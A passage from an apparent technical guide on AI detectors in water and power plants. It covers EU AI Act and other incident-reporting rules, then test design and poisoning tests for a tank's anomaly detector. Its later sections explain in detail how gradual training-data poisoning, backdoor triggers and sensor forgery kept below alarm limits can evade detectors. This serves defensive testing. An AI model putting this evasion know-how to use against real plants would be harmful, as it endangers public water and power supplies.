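The first step is to establish that the AI system malfunctioned. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a system malfunctions if it doesn't perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. The Commission's examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, so a detector that accepts a false water level would count as malfunctioning.

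The next step is to find out whether one of the listed harms occurred. For infrastructure, the disruption has to be both serious and irreversible. The Commission would call a disruption serious if, for example, it threatens lives by cutting off basic supplies, destroys key infrastructure, or disrupts social and economic activities. Almost any large blackout would disrupt social and economic activities, so in practice its classification depends largely on whether the disruption is irreversible.

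The Commission's criteria for an irreversible disruption are stricter. A disruption may be irreversible if the operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or if it destroys specialised equipment that isn't readily available. A substation that is permanently out of action and would take years to replace also counts. So does contamination of water, soil or air, for which the Commission sets no minimum duration.

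This means, oddly, that a week-long blackout that destroyed nothing wouldn't be irreversible, while contamination that the water company flushed out within a day apparently would be. The blackout could still be a serious incident under harm (a), for example if someone died because a medical device lost power. The Commission also counts an injury or illness that puts someone in hospital as serious harm to health.

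Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. If the overflowing tank floods a pump that cost €40,000, the damage would be serious only if the pump were unusable and the damage exceeded €2,000.

The last step is to connect the malfunction to the harm. The Commission would ask whether the harm would have happened in the same form without the malfunction, and a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough. The link can be indirect, as when software misreads a medical scan and the doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The same applies when an operator follows a corrupted model's advice. The link should also hold if the tank's float switch failed too, as long as a working detector would have prevented the overflow.

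The Commission wants to exclude harm that results from wrong or unexpected use and from unexpected errors by users. A vendor might argue that this covers forged data, since nobody intended its model to run on it, but an outside attacker isn't a user of the system in the ordinary sense. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also lists vulnerability to attacks by third parties among the AI risks that the Act addresses. The vendor would have a stronger case if one of the water company's own employees had poisoned the data.

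### Deadlines and the overlap with cyber reporting

Article 73 of the Act, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to report serious incidents. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, so a water company that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

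Two other EU laws already require operators of essential services to report incidents. The NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) aims to keep essential services running, whatever causes a disruption.

| Law | Event | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| AI Act | Death of a person | 10 days |
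| AI Act | Most other serious incidents | 15 days |
| NIS2 | Significant cyber incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| CER | Significant disruption of an essential service, actual or potential | 24 hours |

The deadlines in the AI Act are upper limits. A provider has to report immediately once it has established that the AI system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadlines run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident. If contaminated water kills someone, both the two-day and the ten-day limits seem to apply, and the provider should meet the shorter one. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, which the Commission advises when nobody can yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible.

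In the draft, the Commission also gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If the provider doesn't respond within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. A utility therefore needs an emergency contact at each of its AI vendors.

An exception in Article 73(9) may remove many of these reports. Providers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include infrastructure AI, have to report only breaches of fundamental rights if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. A water company that builds its own model would probably qualify, because NIS2 and CER already require it to report disruptions. A software company that sells models to water companies might not, in which case it would have to report contaminated water under the AI Act.

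The Commission goes further in the draft and applies the exception to whole sectors. Since NIS2 and CER cover road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, it concludes that only breaches of fundamental rights need reporting under the AI Act in those sectors. One of its examples is a load-shedding system that systematically cuts off low-income areas. But elsewhere the Commission describes a vendor learning that its AI caused a severe disruption at a customer's plant. If the disruption is irreversible and the customer has reported it under NIS2, the Commission wants it treated as a serious incident under the AI Act as well.

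Both passages can be right only if there are serious incidents that nobody has to report. The two-day deadline for reporting disruptions to critical infrastructure would then hardly ever apply to the systems most likely to cause them. The legislators can't have wanted that, and a vendor would be unwise to rely on the broad version of the exception.

### Preserving the evidence

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it without delay. Under Article 73(6), the provider must not alter the AI system during the investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it first informs the authorities. The European Commission's draft lists changes that may fall under this rule, such as updating software, modifying log files or sensor data, overwriting training datasets and disabling monitoring tools.

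This is a particular problem for a model that retrains every month, because the next scheduled retraining could replace both the poisoned model and the data it learned from, before anyone has looked at them. Scheduled retraining isn't part of an investigation, so a provider could argue that the rule doesn't cover it, even though the evidence would still be lost.

Under the rule, operators can still protect people by switching to the conventional or manual fallback and leaving the suspect model untouched. They should then suspend retraining and copy the model, its training data, the relevant historian records and the logs. The copies should include earlier versions of the model, because an attack like the one on the tank shows up only over several months. The provider can repair or replace the model once the authorities know what it plans to change.

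If the exception in Article 73(9) removes the duty to report an incident, these safeguards may not apply either, because the article requires them for incidents that the provider has reported. A utility can avoid that gap by writing the same steps into its own emergency plan.

### When the duty begins

The European Commission published its draft guidance in September 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 August, and asked for comments by 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). When it later proposed the Digital Omnibus, it still listed the guidance as under preparation. The draft has blanks where further examples should go. Its criteria for a "serious" or "irreversible" disruption therefore suggest how regulators may think, but they aren't binding.

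The start date of the reporting duty is also unclear. The omnibus didn't postpone Article 73 itself, and the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 has passed. But Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems, and the European Union postponed the rules that define those systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure AI and other uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until those dates, no system is legally high-risk, so no provider can have a duty to report. The law firm Pinsent Masons also lists incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers agreed to delay.

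Many older systems may never come under these rules. If a provider first sells a type of detector before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The same applies to later units of that type. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Monthly retraining probably isn't a change in design, because it adjusts the numbers inside a model but not its structure. A detector that a private utility buys in 2026 could therefore run for decades without its provider having to report a serious incident under the Act.

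### Models outside the rules

Infrastructure AI is high-risk under Annex III only if it is intended for use as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The omnibus changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers a part that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Systems used only to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate work for convenience don't count. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new test as narrower, but notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

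The European Commission has drafted guidelines on how to apply the test, with examples in *Critical Infrastructure*. The table compares some of these examples with attacks that researchers have carried out on similar models.

| Model | High-risk in the draft? | Attack on a similar model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Forged grid measurements got past learned detectors in simulation |
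| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | False vehicle reports lengthened waits in simulation |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | False temperatures caused power cuts in simulation |
| Monitors grid networks only for cyberattacks | No | False readings got past an intrusion detector on a pipeline testbed |

The Commission excludes demand forecasting because other systems handle the core safety functions. This is partly right, since protection relays and spare capacity limit the harm from a bad forecast, and most forecasting errors only cost money. If every forecasting model were classed as high-risk, utilities would put a lot of effort into models that rarely endanger anyone. But the simulations by Chen, Tan and Zhang showed that a false forecast can cause power cuts when spare capacity is low.

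The Commission also gives the example of a model that forecasts grid imbalances at intervals such as 15 minutes. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but doesn't classify the model as high-risk because the link to harm isn't direct. The definition of a serious incident, though, includes indirect harm. A faulty forecast could therefore contribute to someone's death without the model's provider having to report anything, because the model isn't classified as high-risk.

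Models that warn of outages are also outside the draft's scope. The Commission reasons that such a model only gives the control room more information and that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. The Commission is right about false warnings, but an attacker would be more interested in making the model miss a real outage. The Commission would presumably reply that the grid has other safeguards, though that depends on the grid.

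An anomaly detector is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdown, but not if it flags anomalies for a human operator to check. These uses are hard to tell apart in a control room, where the operator may check an anomaly and then decide to shut something down. Under the omnibus, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, so the wording of a product description could affect which rules apply. A buyer should describe in the contract how the plant will use the detector.

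According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines also cover a system only if the organisation that uses it is a designated critical entity under CER. The same tank detector could therefore be high-risk at a large city's water company but not at a small town's. The firm notes that systems used only for cybersecurity are outside the scope, because the Commission distinguishes them from safety components. Yet a system that detects false sensor readings may protect people as well as data.

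The consultation on these guidelines closed on 23 June 2026, a month before the omnibus came into force. Under the final text, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose is to optimise performance. That could bring some forecasting models back into scope. It is safer for testers to start from the harm a model could cause than from its place in a draft list.

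### Rules in the United States and proposals from India

Two American state laws require companies to report safety incidents, but they apply only to developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to report within 72 hours. A water company that trains a small detector on its own records isn't a frontier developer, so neither law would require it to report an overflowing tank.

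The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers critical infrastructure companies but does not specifically address AI. Under the rule that CISA proposed in 2024, covered companies would report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and keep relevant data for at least two years. Substantial incidents include those that seriously affect the safety of operational systems or stop a company from delivering its services. The reporting duty starts only when a final rule takes effect. CISA moved its target for that rule from October 2025 to May 2026, so utilities would need to check its current status before relying on these deadlines.

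Under CIRCIA, whether a utility has to report a failure depends on whether a cyber incident caused it. An overflow could be reportable if an attacker caused it, but would not be if the cause was an ageing sensor. If nobody can determine the cause, the utility may not know whether the reporting period has begun.

*Standardised Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a common record format with fields for an incident's severity, causes and harms. A format like this would let a utility record an attack as the cause and a flood as the harm, without having to label the event as only a safety or only a security incident.

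*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) found that Indian law covers cyberattacks and data breaches but not failures such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. The paper recommends mandatory reports of high-risk AI failures in telecoms, collected by an existing government body. Power and water companies could adopt the same approach, though the proposal is for telecoms and isn't law.

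### Three invented cases

In the first case, engineers at a water company are about to install a new version of the tank's detector when they discover that someone has altered several months of training data. They discard the model before it is used.

In the second, an attacker hides an overloaded power line from a detector that supports shutdown decisions. A protection relay disconnects the line, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and other relays disconnect those too. A city loses power for four hours, but nobody is hurt and no equipment is damaged.

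In the third case, forged flow readings cause a vendor's model to set the wrong chemical dose at a water treatment plant. Contaminated water reaches homes and 12 people go to hospital. In the table, the models in the second and third cases are assumed to be high-risk under the AI Act.

| Regime | Poisoned model found before use | Four-hour blackout | Contaminated drinking water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
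| OECD definitions | AI hazard | AI incident, but not a serious one | Serious AI incident |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Not a serious incident | Not a serious incident, because the disruption is reversible | Serious incident; report within 2 days unless the exception applies |
| NIS2 | Report if the tampering could have caused severe disruption | Report, with an early warning in 24 hours | Report, with an early warning in 24 hours |
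| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Report only if the break-in itself was substantial | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Agarwal and Nene's proposal, if extended to utilities | Unclear, since nothing failed in service | Report as a high-risk AI failure | Report as a high-risk AI failure |

The AI Act does not require a report of the blackout, even though an attacker fooled a high-risk model and cut off a city, because the disruption was not "irreversible". The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident also uses that word, but its definition of an ordinary AI incident covers any disruption of critical infrastructure. A utility that keeps its own incident log would do better to use the ordinary definition.

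The poisoned model is a near miss, and the cyber rules cover it better than the definitions based on harm. NIS2 covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption and allows companies to report near misses voluntarily. The AI Act covers some near misses, since Article 20 requires a provider to inform the authorities if it learns that a high-risk system on the market presents a risk, but this model never left the company that trained it.

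A successful test also produces near misses. If testers find poisoned records before a model goes into service, they may have no legal duty to tell anyone outside the company. They should still record the discovery as a hazard, keep the data, and warn the vendor and any other plant that trains on the same source.

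## Setting up a test: hazards, attackers and pass marks

Testers do better to start from the physical harm and trace it back to the model outputs that could contribute to it, before deciding what an attacker could change and what result counts as a pass. If they start by attacking the model, they will find errors, since almost every model makes some, but they won't know which errors matter.

### From losses to model outputs

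At the drinking-water tank, the two main losses are a flood beside the tank and a town without water. An unsafe state comes before each. Suppose the engineers treat the water level as dangerous above 4.3 metres, because waves could spill over the rim at 4.5 metres, and below 1.4 metres, because the pipes lose pressure (these figures are invented too).

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding ways a system can cause harm even when none of its parts has broken. Analysts list the losses and unsafe states, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and then consider four ways each command or signal in the diagram could be unsafe. The table applies these four ways to the alarm from the tank's anomaly detector.

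| How the alarm could be unsafe | Result at the tank |
| --- | --- |
| It doesn't sound when needed | The pump keeps running and the water passes 4.3 metres |
| It sounds when nothing is wrong | Operators stop the pump needlessly, or learn to ignore the alarm |
| It sounds too late | The operator has no time to stop the pump |
| It stops too soon | The operator restarts the pump while the reading is still false |

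Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each case. The alarm might fail to sound because of poisoned records, a forged pressure signal or a limit that an engineer set too high. STPA covers accidents and attacks in the same analysis.

Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), a method from Idaho National Laboratory, starts from the assumption that a skilled attacker is already inside the network. Managers and engineers first choose the few events that would do the organisation the most harm. They then map the equipment, people, suppliers and information that each event depends on, and plan the attack as a saboteur would. Finally, they look for engineering changes that make the event impossible or much less harmful, such as a float switch that cuts power to a pump.

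STPA is better at tracing a loss to a particular model output, including outputs that do harm only because of how an operator reacts, but it can produce a long list of scenarios. CCE gives a short list and a realistic account of the access an attacker needs, though at a large utility that list might never include a flooded pump house. A sensible approach is to use STPA on the model and then rank the results by consequence, as CCE does. If the company installs the float switch because of that ranking, the switch may improve safety more than any test of the detector.

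The analysis should also cover harm that the attacker didn't intend. *Evaluating Cascading Impact of Attacks on Resilience of Industrial Control Systems* (Hau, Castellanos and Zhou, 2020) gives the example of a tank with an inflow pump and an outflow pump. An attacker who wants to interrupt the supply makes the level sensor read low. The controller stops the outflow pump, as the attacker intended, but it also keeps the inflow pump running, and the tank overflows.

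### Who can change what

The next step is to list everyone who can write to the training data or live inputs. Hau and colleagues define an attacker's capability as a set of sensors and actuators whose data the attacker can manipulate. For a learned model, the set also has to include stored records and the model itself.

| What an attacker could change | Who can already change it |
| --- | --- |
| Live level, pressure and flow signals | Site technicians; anyone who can reprogram the PLC |
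| Past readings in the historian | Database administrators; any software with a write account |
| Notes that mark past periods as normal or faulty | Engineers and control-room staff |
| Alarm limit and retraining schedule | Engineers; the vendor, through remote support |
| The model | The vendor and its suppliers |

If all three live signals pass through the same PLC, an attacker can reach them all with one intrusion, so testers should count points of access rather than sensors.

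The attack budget, which is the limit a test sets on the attacker, follows from the list of access points. It should state how many signals and what share of the training records the attacker can change, by how much, for how long, and with what knowledge of the model. Numbers from other fields can be misleading. Carroll, in *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository*, cites research in which corrupting 0.01% of a dataset, for as little as $60, seriously damaged an AI system. In two years of readings taken once a minute, 0.01% is about 105 readings, or less than two hours. But someone with a write account on the historian could change every level reading in it, so a budget of 0.01% would be too small to represent that attacker.

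MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is a useful checklist at this stage. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, released it in 2021. Carroll explains that MITRE adapted it from its older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks and keeps adding techniques seen in real incidents and in tests by security teams. Testers can note whether each technique is possible at their plant and, if not, what prevents it. They may find an attack they had forgotten, such as tampering with a model before the vendor delivers it. The plant's engineers still have to supply the size and duration of the changes, because ATLAS doesn't cover plant details such as how fast a tank fills.

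### A pass mark in seconds

A pass mark should say whether the plant stays out of the unsafe state. Suppose the pump raises the water by 1 millimetre a second. Just before the water reaches 4 metres, where the PLC would stop the pump, an attacker starts to lower the reported level by 1 millimetre a second relative to the true one. The reading stays just under 4 metres, so the pump keeps running. The margin to the dangerous level is 300 millimetres, which gives this condition:

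detection time + response time < 300 mm ÷ 1 mm/s = 300 seconds

The detector sounds an alarm when the residual exceeds 0.2 metres, and the forgery takes 200 seconds to grow that large. Because the detector calculates the residual only once a minute, the alarm may sound up to 60 seconds after that, leaving the operator as little as 40 seconds to respond. If drills show that operators need two minutes to notice the alarm, decide what to do and stop the pump, the total is 380 seconds. By then the water has reached 4.38 metres, so the plant fails the test even though the detector caught the attack.

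The engineers could lower the limit to 0.1 metres and run the calculation every ten seconds. Detection would then take at most 110 seconds, and the pump would stop within 230 seconds. The lower limit will cause more false alarms, so the specification also needs to set a maximum for them. An automatic stop would remove nearly all of the operator's two-minute delay, but an attacker could then set off false alarms to keep the pump off and drain the tank.

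Testers should forge readings that change at several speeds, because the most abrupt change isn't the most dangerous. If the reading suddenly drops by half a metre, the alarm sounds within a minute and the operator has four minutes left to respond. Testers should take the operator's response time from slow drills, such as those on a night shift, rather than from the average.

Some losses have no single moment at which the harm begins. For these, Hau and colleagues propose an impact ratio, which is the difference between the plant's total output with and without the attack, divided by the total without it. If a plant normally supplies 100 cubic metres an hour for ten hours, and an attack cuts this to 70 for four of those hours, the town receives 120 cubic metres less than the normal 1,000, so the impact ratio is 0.12. Hau and colleagues calculate the ratio from the true state of the process,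 because the readings the controller receives may be forged. A test of the tank likewise needs a record of the true level that the attack can't alter.

### Attackers who avoid the alarm

The 300-second calculation assumes that the forgery eventually sets off the alarm, but a patient attacker could keep the error just below the limit. With a limit of 0.2 metres, the water would rise to almost 4.2 metres and stay there, 0.1 metres below the dangerous level. So a forged level signal alone can't cause an unnoticed overflow at this tank, as long as the detector hasn't learned from false data, but it could if the limit were 0.4 metres.

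Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, studied the same problem in a simulated chemical reactor with safety limits on temperature, pressure and liquid levels. Their detector uses a mathematical model of the plant, not a learned one. At each step it combines the residuals r of all the sensors into one number,

z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

where Σ describes how much the residuals normally vary. An alarm sounds when z exceeds a threshold. The attacker knows the threshold and sets off alarms no more often than the plant's ordinary noise does.

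In one simulation, the attacker slowly lowered the reported liquid level, and the controller filled the reactor to compensate. The reactor overflowed at about hour 67 without an alarm that revealed the problem. The paper says in one passage that the attack had lasted 34 hours and in another that it had lasted 37. In a second simulation, an attack on the pressure readings caused damage after about 18 hours, even though the plant had been deliberately lowering the pressure.

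Azzam and colleagues then calculated in advance whether such an attack could succeed. If x̂ is the state that the control room believes the plant is in, the true state x can lie anywhere in the region

(x − x̂)ᵀΠ⁻¹(x − x̂) ≤ 1

without the detector noticing. The matrix Π sets the size and shape of this region and depends on the plant, its normal noise and the alarm threshold. If the region overlaps with the unsafe states, a hidden attack may be able to cause damage. At the tank, the region is simply the 0.2 metres on either side of the expected level.

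Their software repeats this check while the plant runs, looking about 15 minutes ahead. It gave its most serious warning 19 hours before the overflow and 13 hours before the pressure damage. These warnings mean that an attack could succeed, not that one is happening, and a milder warning was on for most of the time before the first attack. Control-room operators would find that tiresome, but it is less of a problem in test planning, where testers can use the calculation to choose which operating conditions to attack first.

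The detector ran a check every 1.8 seconds with a 5% false alarm rate per check, which means a false alarm roughly every 36 seconds. No operator would tolerate that. A real plant would set a higher threshold, which would let an attacker make larger changes without being detected. The calculation also relies on a linear approximation of the plant, and no equally simple method exists for a neural network detector.

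### Why random trials aren't enough

Suppose testers run 300 random trials and the detector passes all of them. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

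This result is useful for sensor faults and other chance events, provided the trials are independent. Three hundred consecutive minutes from one quiet night are not independent trials.

The result does not apply to inputs that an attacker selects. The backdoor in the earlier example makes the detector ignore any mismatch after two pump starts within a minute. If that trigger occurs by chance in one of 10,000 trials, a set of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it, and testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance. An attacker who knows the trigger can set it off at will, so the detector's failure rate is 0.01% in random testing and 100% under attack.

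The choice of inputs also matters for attacks that need no hidden trigger. In the traffic simulation by Saleh and colleagues, always reporting the maximum number of false vehicles did far more harm than reporting a random number of them.

Testers who choose their attacks can't calculate a failure rate from the results, because the attacks aren't a random sample. They can report the worst outcome they found, the budget they allowed the attacker and how hard they searched. A pass means only that the search found no attack that worked.

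### Setups that mislead

Many tests make the attacker too weak, often to save time. A one-day test can't reveal a poisoning attack that takes five monthly retrainings. A test that lets the attacker forge only one signal doesn't represent an intruder who controls the PLC and can forge all three.

The opposite mistake is to test against an attacker no detector could beat, such as one who forges the level, pressure and flow readings so that they agree. A detector tested alone against this attacker will predictably fail, so it makes more sense to include the float switch in the test and see whether it stops the pump. Testers should drop the scenario only if the plant's design rules it out, for example because the pressure gauge has its own wiring and controller.

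Even a high average accuracy is a poor pass mark. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time is still wrong for about 525 minutes a year. An attack that overflows the tank takes five minutes, so the detector could miss a hundred such attacks and still reach 99.9%.

Companies may also leave the vendor's model out of the test because they can't inspect it or because the vendor has already tested it. But the vendor didn't test it with this tank's pump, sensors and operators. If the vendor won't share details, the company can still feed the model false inputs and record its outputs. This can't rule out a backdoor, so the float switch or another fallback should be able to meet the pass mark without the model.

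### What the standards require

The most complete published standard is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, a European standards body that grew out of telecommunications. The standard requires developers to test every model they release, and operators to test a system before they deploy it. Anyone who plans to use an already released model must re-run the evaluations, so they can't leave a vendor's model out of testing.

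ETSI only recommends independent testers and a new round of security tests after a major update, and it doesn't explain whether a monthly retraining counts as a major update. Companies must analyse threats, but ETSI only recommends that they include data poisoning. The other two attacks it names there, model inversion and membership inference, extract information about the training data and matter little for a water level. ETSI sets no attack budget or numerical pass mark, so a company could meet the standard by testing against a very weak attacker.

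The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a more specific standard to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. The draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate clauses on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, the attacker's assumed knowledge and acceptance criteria. The testing clauses fill only about three pages in total and have to suit every type of high-risk AI, so plants will probably still have to work out their own margins and response times. The draft also lets providers substitute another measure for a technique that isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in their technical documentation.

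The public consultation ran until 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI Act standards could skip the final vote after a positive consultation. Comments on a standard that skips the vote would be addressed only in its next version, so the first edition might keep weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out. A related standard, on quality management for AI, is further along. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the European Commission announced its listing in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October. Companies that follow a listed standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

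ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The pass mark depends on which role the AI has. If the float switch protects the tank, the detector can miss an attack without a flood, but if the detector is itself the safety function, any miss could lead to one. The document is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its planned successor will also discuss how security threats can affect safety, according to BSI, the British standards body. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

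### A specification for the tank's detector

The specification below uses this example's invented figures. For the low level, it assumes that the town draws the water down by 0.5 millimetres a second while the pump is off. At that rate, the water takes 1,200 seconds to fall from 2 metres, where the pump should start, to 1.4 metres.

| Item | Specification |
| --- | --- |
| What to test | The detector with the vendor's model, its monthly retraining, the alarm screen, the operator's response and the float switch |
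| Where | A simulator or test rig, never the tank in service |
| Losses | Flood beside the tank; town without water |
| Unsafe states | Level above 4.3 m or below 1.4 m |
| Unsafe outputs | Missing, late or prematurely cleared alarms; frequent false alarms |
| Attacker A: site technician | Forges the live level signal by any amount for up to 24 hours; knows the model and the alarm limit |
| Attacker B: historian account | Changes up to 100% of level records over six retrainings, by up to 0.1 m more each month, and forges the live level signal to match; knows the retraining schedule |
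| Attacker C: control of the PLC | Forges level, pressure and flow together for up to 24 hours; can't reach the float switch |
| Order of attacks | Simple ones first (frozen reading, fixed offset, replay of an earlier day), then attacks designed around this detector |
| Pass mark, high level | In every attack, the pump stops before the true level reaches 4.3 m; for the 1 mm/s forgery, within 300 seconds |
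| Pass mark, low level | In every attack, the pump starts before the true level falls to 1.4 m; for a forgery that begins at 2 m, within 1,200 seconds |
| False alarms | At most one a week in 12 weeks of clean data that the model hasn't learned from |
| Random faults | 300 independent trials with no missed fault; report separately from the attacks |
| Evidence | True level from the simulator or a separate gauge; model version, data, settings and every failed attempt |
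| Who decides | A process engineer and a security tester, both independent of the vendor |
| When to repeat | In full after a vendor update or a change to sensors, pump or alarm limit; a short set of stored attacks after each retraining |

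## Testing for poisoned training data

The tank's test specification includes an attacker with an account on the data historian, who can rewrite past water levels. Inspecting the records may show whether someone has already done this. Testers have to poison a copy of the data and retrain the model on it to find out how much tampering it would take to flood the tank. A plant needs both the inspection and the poisoning test because someone could still alter clean records later.

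### Why a poisoned model passes ordinary tests

Developers usually measure accuracy on records they held back from training. If those records come from the same historian as the training data, they contain the same false readings, and a model that has learned a false water level scores well for predicting it.

Testing on clean records is better, but it can still miss poisoning. Suppose altered training records have taught the tank's detector to expect readings 0.12 metres too low. A correct reading then produces a residual of 0.12 metres, below the alarm limit of 0.2, so there are no extra false alarms. The detector still catches a burst pipe. But an attacker can now make the live sensor read almost 0.32 metres too low without setting off an alarm. The pump would run until the water reached about 4.32 metres, above the dangerous level of 4.3.

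The only trace of the poisoning is that the average residual on clean data has moved from about zero to 0.12 metres. Testers will see this shift if they report the average, but not if they only count alarms. A backdoor may leave no trace at all unless the test records happen to contain its trigger.

### The test, step by step

Testers first list, for each signal in the training data, the sensor it comes from, every program that handles its values, everyone who can change them, and whether the historian logs changes. They then compare the historian's records with an older backup that the historian's users can't alter. This exposes records that someone rewrote after the backup, but not readings from a tampered sensor, which were already false when the historian stored them.

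Bad data can also get into a training set by accident. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes how attack records can end up among records marked as normal through missing labels, misaligned time periods or careless merging of exported files.

The testers also need a trusted clean set of records that they have checked against something outside the data, such as weekly readings from a measuring stick, and stored where no historian account can write. The set should cover summer and winter, day and night, and periods of pump maintenance, and no model may train on it. A plant that has never made independent measurements can't be sure that any of its records are clean, so it may need several months to collect clean ones.

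The testers then poison a copy of the training data, starting with no poison and raising the attack budget in small steps. At each step, they retrain the model with the plant's own software, including any filter that removes suspicious records, because the attack would look easier without the filter. They repeat each retraining with several random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices made during training, because different seeds can produce slightly different models from the same data. If the detection rate varies by two percentage points between seeds, a drop of one point doesn't show that the poison worked.

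Finally, they measure both the targeted failure and the ordinary accuracy of each retrained model. For the tank, the targeted failure is the highest water level an attacker can reach without an alarm. The table shows this level for an attacker who shifts the recorded level a little further before each of six monthly retrainings. As in the earlier example, the table assumes each retraining fully adapts the model to the latest month. A model that also trains on older records would learn less of the shift.

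| Shift added each month | Shift learned after six retrainings | Highest level without an alarm | False alarms on clean data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 cm | 4.20 m | None |
| 1 cm | 6 cm | 4.26 m | None |
| 2 cm | 12 cm | 4.32 m (dangerous) | None |
| 3 cm | 18 cm | 4.38 m (dangerous) | None |
| 5 cm | 30 cm | 4.50 m (at the rim) | Constant |
| 10 cm | 60 cm | Overflow | Constant |

The detector fails once the shift reaches 2 centimetres a month. The largest shifts do the most harm, but they are easy to discover because a model trained on them raises a false alarm on every clean record. Shifts of 2 or 3 centimetres a month are also dangerous, but they cause no false alarms. A tester who tried only 10 centimetres a month might wrongly conclude that testing on clean records reveals this kind of poisoning.

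### A demonstration on a water plant's detector

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) was the first paper to show that an attacker could poison a neural network that monitors an industrial plant and retrains on live data. An earlier preprint, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), had suggested that such detectors resist poisoning better than models that classify images or malware.

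The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and rebuilds the input from them. It rebuilds familiar readings accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large residual (the difference between a reading and its reconstruction) suggests something is wrong. The detector raises an alarm only if the residual stays above a threshold for several readings in a row, to avoid false alarms from brief spikes. The plant periodically retrains the autoencoder on recent readings, leaving out any that set off the alarm.

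The attacker controls one sensor. The controller and the detector both receive that sensor's false readings, so the attacker can't send them different values. The attacker also knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. Kravchik and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial plants.

The attacker has a particular attack in mind, such as reporting a low level while a tank overflows, and wants the retrained detector to treat it as normal. This is a problem with two levels. The plant picks the model settings that best fit its training data, and the attacker picks the poison while anticipating what the plant's training will do with it:

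minimise E(A, w\*) over P, where w\* = the w that minimises T(D ∪ P, w)

D is the clean training data, P is the poison and w stands for the model's settings. T is the error that training tries to reduce, and E is the detector's error on the planned attack A. The smaller E becomes, the more normal the attack looks. The attacker must also keep both the poison and normal readings from setting off the alarm. The attacker can't change w directly and has to retrain a copy of the detector to see what each new piece of poison does.

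Kravchik and colleagues generated poisoned training data in two ways. The simpler method starts with normal readings and moves towards the planned attack in the largest steps that cause no alarm, retraining the model after each step. The other works backwards through the training process to calculate how changing the poisoned data would affect the finished model.

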